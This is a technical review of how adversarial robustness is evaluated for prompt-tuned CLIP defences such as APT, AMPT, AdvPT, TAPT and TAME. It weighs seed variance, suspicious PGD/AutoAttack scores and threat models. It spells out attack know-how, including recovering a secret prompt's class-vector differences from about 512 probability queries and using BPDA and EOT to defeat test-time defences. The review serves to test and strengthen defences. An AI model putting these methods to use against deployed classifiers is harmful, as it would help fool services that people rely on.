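The few published figures on random seeds don't show whether AMPT's lead in the average is larger than the variation between seeds. Zhou and colleagues report a standard deviation of about two points for FAP's average. If that applied here, the gap between two single runs would have a standard error of 2.8 points, far more than AMPT's lead. But FAP has image-side prompts and an ordinary encoder, so it may well vary more. For convolutional image classifiers without prompts, *Robust Mixture of Expert Training* (2023) lists robust accuracies with margins of about ±0.1 to ±0.6 points. AMPT's lead would hold with a margin of 0.1, but with a margin of 0.6 a single run of each method would be inconclusive.

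The choice of training images probably affects EuroSAT more than any other dataset, because its training set has only 160 images (16 from each of ten classes), compared with 16,000 for ImageNet. EuroSAT also shows the largest change of order in the table, and that change could depend on which images were drawn. Repeating the training with several draws, and giving both methods the same images each time, would separate this effect from the effect of the attack.

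Training length may also differ between the methods. For most datasets, Li and colleagues trained APT for 200 passes through the data when they had 16 or more images per class. Zhao and colleagues trained AMPT for 50. Zhao and colleagues may have reused Li and colleagues' APT prompts or results, because several averages in the two papers agree to two decimals, which would be rare for separate training runs. The matching averages are 51.06% clean accuracy for the shared context with 16 images per class, and 59.43% clean and 27.05% robust accuracy for class-specific contexts.

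If APT did train for longer, the comparison on unseen datasets is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues found, with the same encoder size and budget, that prompts tuned on Caltech101 lose robustness on new classes as training continues. Zhao and colleagues also tuned on Caltech101 for this comparison, so part of AMPT's lead on unseen datasets could come from stopping earlier.

### When AutoAttack leaves more accuracy than PGD

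AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD, so a model's accuracy should not be clearly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. A few images might still be classified correctly under AutoAttack but not under ordinary PGD, because AutoAttack doesn't run that version.

Across the four settings, including the results for AdvPT and the hand-engineered prompt with the 16-image comparison, 104 of 106 pairs of scores pass this check. In the first exception, APT's shared context with the full training data scores 24.51% on EuroSAT under PGD and 29.79% under AutoAttack, a difference of 428 images in the wrong direction. In the second, the hand-engineered prompt scores 11.17% on DTD under PGD and 20.51% under AutoAttack, a difference of 158 images. Both gaps are far too large to be sampling error, and each pair of scores is supposed to cover the same test images.

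Li and colleagues' averages for the same prompts suggest which score in each pair is wrong.

| Prompt and attack | Average, Li and colleagues | Average, Zhao and colleagues | Change that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT, shared context, PGD | 24.76 | 23.69 | EuroSAT from 24.5 to 36.3 |
| APT, shared context, AutoAttack | 19.69 | 19.58 | |
| Hand-engineered, PGD | 10.34 | 10.40 | |
| Hand-engineered, AutoAttack | 8.55 | 9.50 | DTD from 20.5 to 10.0 |

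The averages nearly agree in the two rows without a suspicious score and differ by about a point in the other two. The corrected values would also fit the other results. With the full training data, AMPT scores 37.7% on EuroSAT under PGD and APT with class-specific contexts scores 38.3%, so 36.3% for APT would be unremarkable. If the printed 24.5% were right, APT would be slightly less robust to PGD on EuroSAT with the full training set than with 16 images per class, even though its AutoAttack score rose by 13 points. On DTD, the three tuned prompts keep between 87% and 90% of their PGD accuracy under AutoAttack. The hand-engineered prompt would keep 90% if the corrected score of 10.0% were right, but the printed score implies 184%.

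The cause can only be inferred. A typing error in the final table is unlikely, because the printed averages include the odd scores. On DTD, a wrong first digit would not explain the figure anyway, since no whole number of correct answers out of 1,692 gives 10.51%. The PGD and AutoAttack runs may have used different saved prompts on EuroSAT, or different templates on DTD. There is slight evidence for different templates, because the hand-engineered prompt's clean accuracy on DTD is 27.1% in Zhao and colleagues' table and 26.3% in Li and colleagues', and a fixed prompt on a fixed model should score the same each time. A different template or different image processing could produce that gap. Someone may also have copied a result from the wrong run before calculating the averages. None of this implies anything worse than an ordinary mistake in handling hundreds of results.

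AMPT's apparent 13.2-point lead under PGD on EuroSAT contributes 1.2 points to its average lead of 2.16 points. Against Li and colleagues' average for APT, the average lead under PGD falls to 1.09 points, so about half of the reported gain may be spurious, although AMPT still ranks first. The average lead under AutoAttack hardly changes, falling from 1.58 to 1.47 points, and is now larger than the lead under PGD.

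With 16 images per class, the hand-engineered prompt ranks last of the four methods on DTD under PGD but first under AutoAttack, ahead of AMPT. Across all 11 datasets, the winner changes between the two attacks in seven of the 66 pairwise comparisons. Three of these changes come from the hand-engineered prompt's AutoAttack score on DTD. Replacing that score with 10.0% leaves only the four changes between APT and AMPT, the two closest methods on average.

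### Whether several prompts cope better with a new attack

Zhao and colleagues designed AMPT to generalise better across attacks, which is a more demanding aim than raising average robustness. If they succeeded, AMPT should keep a larger share of its PGD accuracy when the attack changes to AutoAttack.

With 16 images per class, AMPT keeps 79.0% of its average PGD accuracy under the other attack, and APT keeps 77.3%. Almost all of this difference comes from EuroSAT, without which the shares are 79.1% and 78.9%. With class-specific contexts, they are 83.2% and 83.1%. For the shared context with full training data, AMPT keeps 81.9%, while APT keeps 82.7% by Zhao and colleagues' averages or 79.5% by Li and colleagues'. AMPT is somewhat more accurate under both attacks, but there is little sign that it keeps a larger share of its accuracy when the attack changes.

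A likely reason is that AMPT trains on the same three-step PGD attack as APT, so its additional prompts are not trained on any new kind of attacked image. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier prompt-tuning methods for relying on attacks such as PGD, whose altered images lack diversity. Its method, ER-APT, adds a genetic search to the gradient attack during training, which varies the images and not just the prompts.

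Zhao and colleagues also chose AMPT's number of prompts and a setting of its router from PGD results on Caltech101. They apparently measured them on test images, because the baseline score equals APT's test score. This could favour AMPT under PGD on that dataset, but the effect is probably small, since the scores for 3 to 10 prompts range only from 59.6% to 60.1%, and AMPT's lead on Caltech101 is larger under AutoAttack.

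### What per-image results would add

AMPT ranks above APT on any weighted mean of the published PGD and AutoAttack averages, with or without the suspicious EuroSAT score. It probably also ranks above APT under the union of the two attacks.

The analysis of individual datasets lacks a record of which images each defence classified correctly. Publishing this record would take only about 17 kilobytes per defence and attack, at one bit for each of the 133,696 images in the 11 test sets. Anyone could then compute $b$ and $c$ for every dataset, find the union accuracy and compare PGD with AutoAttack on the same 5,000 ImageNet images.

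The files would also help to explain results such as APT's on EuroSAT, where at least 428 images fooled the model under PGD but not under AutoAttack. The saved PGD versions of those images could be run through the model with the prompt used in the AutoAttack test. If they still fool it, AutoAttack missed errors that PGD found. If they don't, the two tests probably used different prompts.

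## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows about the prompt

In the comparison of APT with AMPT, the attacker had the exact prompt under test. An attacker with CLIP's public weights but not the tuned prompt has to compute gradients with a different prompt, which makes the same algorithm much less effective at the same budget. With APT's shared context, CLIP classifies 24.8% of images correctly under PGD when the attacker uses the tuned prompt, and at least 35.3% when the attacker uses an untuned one.

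### How the prompt enters the attack

The attacker changes only pixels, but the gradient that guides those changes depends on the text. Write $u(x)$ for the image vector scaled to length 1 and $\hat g_j$ for the vector of class $j$ scaled in the same way, so the logit is $z_j = s\,u(x)\cdot\hat g_j$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla_x L = s\,J(x)^{\top}\Big(\sum_i p_i\,\hat g_i-\hat g_y\Big),$$

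where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the image vector with respect to the pixels. The bracket gives a direction for the image vector to move in, away from the true class and towards the classes the model currently finds likely. $J(x)$ translates that direction into pixel changes.

An attacker with the wrong prompt still has the right $J(x)$, because the image encoder is the same, but has the wrong class vectors and probabilities. The error depends on how differently the two prompts separate the classes. Adding the same vector to every $\hat g_i$ doesn't change the probabilities, and because they add up to 1, it doesn't change the bracket either. A substitute prompt therefore works as well as the real one if it reproduces the differences between class vectors.

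### Attacks on hand-engineered prompts

Li and colleagues tested a classifier with each of six untuned prompts, and attacked it using each of the same six. Four use ordinary wording, and the other two put random letters or random digits before the class name. The attack is PGD with 100 steps, apparently at 4/255 on the TeCoA backbone, since the scores match those of the hand-engineered prompt in that setting. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over 11 datasets, with a row for each classifier prompt and a column for each attacker prompt.

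| Classifier's prompt | "[CLASS]" | "a photo of a" | "an image of a" | "this is a photo of a" | Letters | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[CLASS]" | 9.97 | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
| "a photo of a" | 11.32 | 10.40 | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
| "an image of a" | 11.16 | 10.47 | 10.42 | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
| "this is a photo of a" | 11.45 | 10.55 | 10.70 | 10.61 | 13.81 | 12.61 |
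| Letters | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | 8.53 | 9.59 |
| Digits | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | 9.40 |

The attack is strongest with the matching prompt in every row except "this is a photo of a [CLASS]", where "a photo of a [CLASS]" makes it stronger by only 0.06 points. On average, accuracy is 1.1 points higher when the attacker uses a wrong prompt than when the attacker uses the matching one.

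Swapping one of the three templates that mention a photo or an image for another changes the score by at most 0.3 points, so an attacker who knows only that the classifier uses some such phrase can guess the wording with almost no loss in attack strength. If the attacker uses random letters instead of the matching prompt, accuracy on these templates is about three points higher, which makes them look roughly 30% more robust.

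A tester could save computing time by attacking every image once, with one standard template, and reusing the results for every defence. This would mean comparing the prompts within a single column. In the column for "this is a photo of a", the prompt with that wording ranks fourth of six, although it ranks first when every prompt faces a matching attack. The top four in that column differ by about 0.1 points, which is too small to establish an order. Even so, a fixed attack prompt biases the comparison against the defences that resemble it most.

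### Attacks on tuned prompts

Li and colleagues also used the six untuned prompts to attack APT prompts tuned on the full training data, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Attacker's prompt | APT, shared context | APT, class-specific contexts |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned prompt | 24.76 | 27.05 |
| "[CLASS]" | 35.78 | 42.43 |
| "a photo of a [CLASS]" | 35.30 | 42.09 |
| "an image of a [CLASS]" | 35.37 | 42.10 |
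| "this is a photo of a [CLASS]" | 35.26 | 42.04 |
| Random letters | 37.92 | 44.17 |
| Random digits | 36.58 | 43.35 |

When the attacker doesn't know the prompt, robust accuracy is at least 10.5 points higher for the shared context and 15.0 points higher for class-specific contexts. These gaps are larger than most differences between defences. Under PGD, class-specific contexts lead the shared context by 2.3 points, and AMPT's largest average lead over APT was 2.2. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the shared context's score by only 5.1 points. PGD with an untuned prompt is nearly as weak as TPGD.

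The gap could also distort the comparison with the baseline. If a tester attacked everything with "a photo of a [CLASS]", a classifier using that template would score 10.4%, because the attack matches it exactly, while APT's shared context would score 35.3%. APT's lead would be 24.9 points, compared with 14.4 when each prompt is tested with its own attack. APT's class-specific contexts stay ahead of its shared context for all seven attack prompts, but their lead grows from 2.3 points to between 6.3 and 6.8.

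Class-specific contexts may gain more from secrecy because tuning a separate context for each class can move the class vectors further from where an ordinary template puts them. But an attacker without the prompt can still lower accuracy substantially. For the shared context, the best untuned attack prompt lowers accuracy by 19.7 points from its clean level of 55.0%, about two thirds of the drop the tuned prompt causes. For class-specific contexts, the fraction is just over half.

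Li and colleagues ran this test to check for gradient masking. If the tuned prompt had just made its own gradients useless, images attacked with other prompts should have fooled the classifier more often. They fooled it less often in all 12 cases, which is good evidence against masking by the prompt. The test would probably not detect masking inside the image encoder, because all seven attacks compute their gradients through it.

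Li and colleagues also argue that their main evaluation is already adaptive with respect to the prompt, since the attacker uses the same prompt as the classifier. The attacker can read the prompt but not change it. Changing both the prompt and the image would presumably do more damage, but they consider this outside their threat model (their assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do).

### AdvPT's original attacker

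For AdvPT, the other early text-only method, what the attacker knows decides whether the defence helps at all. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* assumes an attacker who has the weights of both encoders but does not know that the defender has tuned the prompt. The main attack doesn't use the text encoder. It looks for the altered image whose vector differs most from that of the original:

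$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

TPGD also maximises a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but between class probabilities, which depend on the prompt. AdvPT's version uses neither the prompt nor the class labels, so it can move the image vector a long way without moving it towards any wrong class.

AdvPT uses the same objective for training. It attacks each training image once, with ten steps at 8/255, and stores the resulting vectors. It then discards the image encoder and tunes 32 context vectors so that each stored vector matches the text of its true class. Training is fast because the slow step, the attack, runs only once per image. But the attacked images are fixed before tuning starts, so the prompt can adapt to attacks that aren't updated as it changes.

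For any prompt $v$ and any fixed change $\delta^*$ within the budget,

$$L\big(x+\delta^*,\,t(v),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(x+\delta,\,t(v),\,y\big).$$

AdvPT lowers the loss on stored attacked images, whereas APT tries to lower the loss against an attacker who responds to the finished prompt. A low loss on stored images is weak evidence that the prompt will resist such an attacker. Li and colleagues' variant of APT, which needs less computation, has the same weakness because it reuses its attacked images.

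The original tests used ordinary CLIP encoders and eight datasets. PGD ran for 40 steps with a budget of 16/255, four times the budget in the APT tests. Zhang et al. also report AutoAttack results in the conference version. That attack is meant to separate each image from the text of its true class, and it presumably used the hand-engineered prompts, because the attacker doesn't know about the tuned ones.

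A third attack, RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation), comes from Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*. RAP is a transfer attack. PGD on a substitute model often finds an image that fools that model only within a very small region, so a slightly different model still classifies it correctly. RAP looks for an image that keeps working when something disturbs it:

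$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n} L_{\text{sub}}(x+\delta+n,\,y),$$

where $L_{\text{sub}}$ is the substitute's loss. At each step, RAP first finds the disturbance $n$ that does most to undo the attack, then improves $\delta$ with that disturbance in place. Qin and colleagues ran it for 400 steps at 16/255.

On CLIP's B/16 encoder, the averages over the eight datasets are as follows.

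| Attack | Hand-engineered prompt | AdvPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| PGD on image vectors | 13.6 | 37.0 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| RAP | 50.3 | 59.6 |

AdvPT leads under every attack. On the larger L/14 encoder, its lead is 22 points under PGD, 15 under AutoAttack and 10 under RAP.

CLIP with the hand-engineered prompt looks weak under PGD and fairly strong under RAP because only PGD uses CLIP's own gradients. The substitute for RAP was ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for each of the other datasets. CLIP's B/16 encoder has a different architecture and learned from captions, so many changes that fool ResNet-50 do not fool CLIP. RAP lowers CLIP's accuracy from 66.1% to 28.6% on ImageNet, the only dataset for which the whole substitute had been trained, but only from 89.1% to 79.9% on Oxford Pets. The 50.3% average therefore mostly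 reflects how poorly the attack transfers.

AdvPT's gain under RAP also mostly reflects its higher accuracy on clean images rather than greater robustness. It leads by 10.2 points on clean images and 9.3 under RAP, where both prompts keep about three quarters of their clean accuracy.

On EuroSAT, AdvPT with the B/16 encoder has 55.4% accuracy under PGD but 40.6% under RAP. PGD has access to CLIP's image encoder, while RAP is built on an unrelated network, so PGD should do at least as well. It probably missed many errors, likely because its objective ignores the classes.

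### AdvPT against an attacker who knows the prompt

Zhang and colleagues, who also developed AdvPT, later called this threat model restricted. When they introduced NAP-Tuning, they gave the attacker both encoders and the tuned prompt, and replaced the objective with

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(t(v))),\; y\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. This attack aims directly at a wrong answer from the prompt in use. They ran it on AdvPT at only 1/255. The table compares the two evaluations on the eight datasets they share, with the same type of encoder.

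| Attack | Attacker knows the tuned prompt | Budget | Hand-engineered prompt | AdvPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on image vectors | No | 16/255 | 13.6 | 37.0 |
| PGD on cross-entropy | Yes | 1/255 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| AutoAttack | No | 16/255 (presumed) | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| AutoAttack | Yes | 1/255 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

AdvPT's 23-point lead under PGD becomes a two-point deficit. On the B/32 encoder, with all 11 datasets, AdvPT is instead 1.4 points ahead. These small, opposite differences suggest that tuning made no useful difference.

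The smaller budget makes the result more convincing because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so AdvPT's true robust accuracy can't be higher at 16/255 than at 1/255. The original scores of 37.0% and 17.3% were therefore far too high as estimates of AdvPT's accuracy against an attacker who has the prompt. This conclusion assumes that the prompts in the two evaluations are about equally robust. Their clean accuracies on these datasets are within half a point of each other, which makes a large difference in robustness less likely.

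The two PGD tests differ in both the objective and the attacker's knowledge, so the drop can't be attributed to knowledge alone. The hand-engineered prompt also scores lower in the new test, even though its wording was never secret, which suggests that the new objective matters. The AutoAttack results are better evidence for the effect of knowledge, because both versions attack the match between image and text.

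AdvPT still seems to help a little against an attacker without access to the model, since it beat the hand-engineered prompt by 5.7 points under M-Attack on the B/16 encoder.

AdvPT does better on a robust backbone. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it in APT's setting, with the TeCoA encoder, a budget of 4/255 and an attacker who knows the prompt. The first version of their AMPT paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, reports these averages over 11 datasets.

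| Prompt | PGD, 16 images per class | PGD, full data | AutoAttack, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered | 10.40 | 10.40 | 9.50 |
| AdvPT | 13.13 | 15.30 | 13.56 |
| APT, shared context | 20.26 | 23.69 | 19.58 |

AdvPT now beats the hand-engineered prompt even though the attacker knows both prompts. This is probably because the robust encoder limits how far an attack can move the image vector, so the stored training vectors better represent later attacks. However, with full training data, AdvPT scores below the hand-engineered prompt under PGD on ImageNet (9.1% against 10.3%) and Oxford Pets (13.0% against 14.3%).

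AdvPT scored 37.0% in its original PGD test and 15.30% here, but the encoder, budget and datasets also changed, so the drop does not isolate the effect of the attacker knowing the prompt. The comparison between AdvPT and APT within the table is more informative. With 16 images per class, AdvPT's 13.1% is close to the 12.3% that Li and colleagues found for a shared context tuned on a fixed set of attacked images. This suggests that AdvPT trails APT mainly because its training images do not change with the prompt.

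### Whether a defender can rely on a secret prompt

It is reasonable to test against the weaker attacker. CLIP's weights are public, but a company that tunes a prompt for its own service need not publish it. A shared context is also small enough to store privately and replace easily. Qin and colleagues point out that deployed models are often hidden from their users. *AdvCLIP* (2023) studies an attacker who has downloaded the encoders without knowing what task they will serve, and who builds a single patch meant to disrupt many tasks. Assuming that such attackers know the prompt makes a test too pessimistic.

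The main objection is that a secret prompt can become known without any change to the classifier, for example if an employee leaks it or a company ships it inside an app. If the prompts became public, the accuracy of APT with a shared context would fall from about 35% to 25% under PGD, and AdvPT on an ordinary encoder would lose nearly all its protection.

An attacker may not need a leaked prompt. The six untuned prompts are ones that someone unaware of the defence might try. An attacker who knew about it could run APT on similar images and attack with the resulting prompt, which would probably be a closer substitute for the tuned one. Li and colleagues did not test this, so 35.3% may overstate robustness even while the prompt stays secret. Attacks such as Square need only the classifier's scores, not the prompt.

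The scores can also reveal what the prompt contributes. For a fixed text prompt,

$$\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_i(x)} = s\,u(x)\cdot(\hat g_j-\hat g_i).$$

Anyone with the right image encoder can compute $u(x)$, and the service supplies the probabilities. CLIP's B/32 encoder produces 512-number vectors, so each difference $\hat g_j-\hat g_i$ has 512 unknowns, and 512 images with linearly independent vectors are enough to solve for them. One query returns the probabilities of all classes, so the same 512 queries are enough to find every difference. These differences are all the attacker needs to compute the PGD gradient exactly.

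The calculation would take more queries if the service rounded its probabilities, and would be much harder if it returned only the winning label. AMPT would resist this simple version because its router changes the class vectors from image to image. But hiding the prompt gives little lasting protection to APT or AdvPT when the service reports full probabilities.

A defender could keep the tuned prompt secret and replace it regularly. This would help only if adversarial images made against one tuned prompt usually failed against the next. The published tests don't show whether they do, because they compare tuned prompts only with untuned ones. An experiment could check this by tuning several prompts from different random seeds and testing each on images made against the others.

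### Why the results should stay separate

An attacker who knows the tuned prompt and one who doesn't are both realistic enough to test, but the average of their results represents neither. APT's shared context averages 34.4% over the seven attack prompts, almost ten points above its score when the attacker knows the prompt. About 95% of the variance across the seven results is between the tuned attack prompt and the other six, and for class-specific contexts the share is 98%.

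On the B/16 encoder, AdvPT has no advantage over the hand-engineered prompt against an attacker who knows the prompt. An average over the two PGD tests would hide this and make tuning appear to double robustness, with 19.8% for AdvPT and 9.1% for the hand-engineered prompt. A weighted mean would need the probability that an attacker knows the prompt, which robustness tests cannot measure.

The score with the prompt known should come first, because it doesn't depend on keeping the prompt secret. Scores for substitute prompts and transfer attacks can be reported alongside it under their own labels. These labels need to be specific, since "white-box" was used for both of AdvPT's attackers. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) usefully lists what its attacker knows: the encoder weights, the prompt templates, the class names and the ordinary classification procedure. For defences that change the prompt or the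 image at inference, such as *TAME* (2026), the list should also include whether the attacker knows how the defence makes those changes.

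## Tests of prompts that are re-tuned for each test image

An attacker can target a tuned prompt only if it is known and fixed. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt again for each image, so the prompt that will classify an attacked image does not exist yet when the attacker alters that image. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that re-tuning raises average accuracy under PGD from 22.7% to 48.1% with CLIP's B/16 encoder and a budget of 1/255.

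Most published results for prompts re-tuned on each test image come from attacks that ignore the re-tuning. When researchers attacked the complete procedure of two related defences, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 7.2% for one and from 45.2% to 17.5% for the other.

### How TAPT adjusts a prompt

TAPT's main version inserts two learnable vectors into each of nine layers in both encoders. Before any testing, Wang and colleagues tune one set of these prompts on attacked ImageNet images and another on clean ones. With each set in place, they pass ImageNet through the image encoder and store the mean and variance of its vectors at every layer. The prompts tuned on attacked images are the starting point for every test image.

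When an image arrives, TAPT does the following.

1. Make 63 random crops and flips of the image, which give 64 views together with the original.
2. Classify each view with the starting prompts and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy. The entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, is low when one class has nearly all the probability.
3. Average the class probabilities of the kept views to get $\bar p$, and compute the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of their vectors at each layer $l$.
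4. Adjust the prompts with a single optimisation step that lowers the loss below.
5. Classify the image with the adjusted prompts, then restore the starting prompts.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{TAPT}} = H(\bar p) + \alpha\, D_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{clean}},$$

where, for an encoder with $N$ layers,

$$D_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\Big(\|\mu_l-\mu_l^{\text{adv}}\|_1 + \|\sigma_l^2-\sigma_l^{2,\text{adv}}\|_1\Big).$$

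$D_{\text{clean}}$ has the same form but uses the statistics stored with the clean prompts, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The entropy of the average is low only when the views are confident and agree. The method uses no labels, so it depends on random cropping to weaken the attack enough for the confident views to favour the right class.

Both parts of the loss improve robustness. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack is 21.2% with the starting prompts, 28.7% with the alignment terms alone, 38.3% with the entropy term alone, and 48.2% with the full loss. Restoring the prompts after each image matters even more. When Wang and colleagues let the adjustments accumulate over the whole test set, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 49.9% to 0.5%.

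### How R-TPT and TAME differ

R-TPT, from Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, needs no preparation. It tunes only a text prompt of four context vectors, starting from "a photo of a". It also changes the entropy term, which splits exactly into two parts. For $n$ kept views with predictions $p^1,\dots,p^n$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\Big(H(p^b) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big).$$

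Minimising the divergence pulls every view's prediction towards the average prediction. The attacked original image is often among the most confident views, so it can distort that average and draw the other predictions towards the wrong class. R-TPT therefore drops the divergence and minimises only the entropy of each view.

R-TPT then takes a weighted vote over all 64 views. A view gets more weight if its image vector is close to those of its nearest neighbours among the other views. For an attacked image, the original view usually gets a weight near zero.

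Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from voting over randomly cropped and mixed views of the test image, and prompt tuning adds a little more. In Sheng and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50 encoder, undefended CLIP averaged 2.4% accuracy under PGD. Tuning the prompt without a vote raised this to 3.6%, while a plain average over the views with no tuning reached 41.3%. The complete method reached 45.8%.

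*TAME* extends TAPT by replacing its single set of prompts with five. A router mixes the five sets using weights that depend on the image and add up to 1. The test-time step updates both the prompts and the router, and an extra loss term penalizes reliance on a single set and similarity between the sets. TAME also uses 256 views per image where TAPT uses 64, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the mixture.

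Newer methods still rely on random views. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores each view by how stable its prediction is and how close it is to the other views, and *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to guide both the views and the vote.

### Results attack by attack

*TAME* compares the three methods under four attacks at 1/255. The figures are averages over 11 datasets, and all the learned prompts except R-TPT's were tuned on ImageNet.

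| Defence | PGD, B/16 | CW, B/16 | DI, B/16 | AutoAttack, B/16 | PGD, B/32 | AutoAttack, B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Fixed prompts in both encoders | 22.7 | 8.4 | 27.5 | 17.2 | 20.8 | 11.0 |
| FAP | 22.1 | 11.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 | 23.6 | 18.9 |
| TAME's mixture without re-tuning | 25.7 | 10.6 | 34.7 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 5.8 |
| R-TPT | 48.9 | 51.5 | 45.1 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 46.3 |
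| TAPT | 48.1 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 53.8 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| TAME | 51.6 | 55.0 | 50.9 | 54.1 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

TAME has the highest average in every column. Under AutoAttack, it averages 54.1% with B/16 and 49.1% with B/32, only 0.3 and 0.1 points above TAPT. That lead comes from ImageNet, the dataset used to prepare the prompts for both methods. On the other ten datasets, TAPT is ahead by about 0.2 or 0.3 points with either encoder.

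Judged by the usual summaries, the mean and standard deviation, re-tuning seems to make robustness both higher and more even. On B/16, it raises the mean of TAME's four scores from 20.5% to 52.9% and cuts their standard deviation from 10.3 points to 1.7.

AutoAttack should not be weaker than PGD if both are aimed at the classifier under test. It leaves less accuracy than PGD for every defence with fixed prompts, but more for all three re-tuned defences, on both encoders. CW is also milder than PGD against every re-tuned defence, although it is the most damaging attack on FAP.

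### Attacks on a model no longer in use

The odd order probably arises because the attacks target a different classifier from the one being tested. Sheng and colleagues compute the altered images on CLIP before adaptation, and argue that this is realistic because attackers have open-source models but do not know the defender's algorithm. Wang and colleagues call their attacker white-box, but their attack formula includes only CLIP's two encoders, not the learned prompts or the re-tuning.

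Write $F$ for the fixed model and $D$ for the complete defence, including the random views and the prompt adjustment. The attacker finds

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

and the tester counts how often $D$ classifies $x+\delta^*$ correctly. Each such attack is a transfer attack from $F$ to $D$. PGD, CW and AutoAttack find different ways to fool $F$, and all of them succeed almost every time. Their agreement about $D$ shows only that images which fool fixed CLIP often fail against the re-tuned version. Images designed to fool $D$ could do far more damage, and no attack in the suite looks for them.

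AutoAttack provides much less variety here. It normally runs its four attacks in sequence and drops an image once one of them has fooled the model. Undefended CLIP is so fragile that the first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, probably fools it on nearly every image, leaving few images for the other three. Square Attack would also query $F$ rather than $D$, so it could not detect masked gradients in $D$.

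CW has a different weakness because it usually searches for the smallest change that fools the model. A change that only just fools $F$ may stop working after a slight shift in the prompt or the crop.

Sheng and colleagues' tables suggest how much robust accuracy depends on which model is attacked. Two of the tables list the TeCoA encoder at the same budget of 4/255 and with identical clean accuracy on all eight datasets (33.4% on average), but its robust accuracy is 13.1% in one and 32.2% in the other. An attack on TeCoA itself would explain the lower figure, and images altered to attack ordinary CLIP would explain the higher one. If so, the attack on TeCoA reduced its accuracy by 20 points, compared with only one point for the attack on CLIP.

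The same problem may affect the comparison between TAPT and fixed prompts. If the attacker knew the fixed prompts but attacked TAPT through plain CLIP, part of TAPT's 25-point gain comes from hiding the starting prompts rather than from re-tuning them.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that such tests often mislead. Of nine defences from that year's ICLR conference, seven relied on gradients that were useless to an ordinary attacker. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks in their original papers. They found no single attack strategy that works against every defence and recommended designing each attack for the specific defence being tested. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) applies the same principle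 to test-time defences for CLIP, especially those with steps that have no useful gradient.

Two standard tools that help are expectation over transformation, which the EOT-PGD attack on CLBP used, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the complete defence to get a prediction, but when computing the gradient, it replaces any step that lacks a useful gradient with a simple substitute. The simplest substitute is the identity, which treats the step as if it had left its input unchanged.

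TAPT needs both tools. Its views are random, and its choice of the most confident 10% is a hard cut-off. The prompt adjustment itself may also mask the gradient. TAPT uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. If the optimiser starts afresh for every image, that estimate comes from the same gradient $g$, and the first step is roughly

$$\Delta v \approx -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

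where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A tiny change in the pixels rarely flips the sign of any component of $g$, so the derivative of the adjusted prompt is close to zero almost everywhere, although larger pixel changes do alter the prompt.

An attacker can get round this by re-tuning the prompt at every attack step and holding it fixed while computing the gradient of the final prediction. The added computing time is manageable. Wang and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.165 seconds per image for TAPT, so re-tuning for 100 attack steps on 1,000 images would take under five hours on one GPU, not counting any averaging over random draws.

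### TAPT's own adaptive test

The supplement to *TAPT* describes two adaptive attacks. The "defence-aware" attacker knows that the prompt changes with the input, so it varies the image during the attack, as DI does. The "white-box" attacker raises both CLIP's usual loss and TAPT's alignment loss. The ordinary PGD results for the same encoder and budget come from *TAME*.

| Attack on TAPT | Average | ImageNet | EuroSAT | Food101 |
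|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.1 | 50.0 | 36.2 | 65.7 |
| "Defence-aware" | 50.1 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| "White-box" | 46.3 | 48.9 | 29.5 | 63.5 |

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as a dilemma for the attacker, who can either ignore the defence and face a robust classifier, or account for it and get a less effective attack that converges much more slowly.

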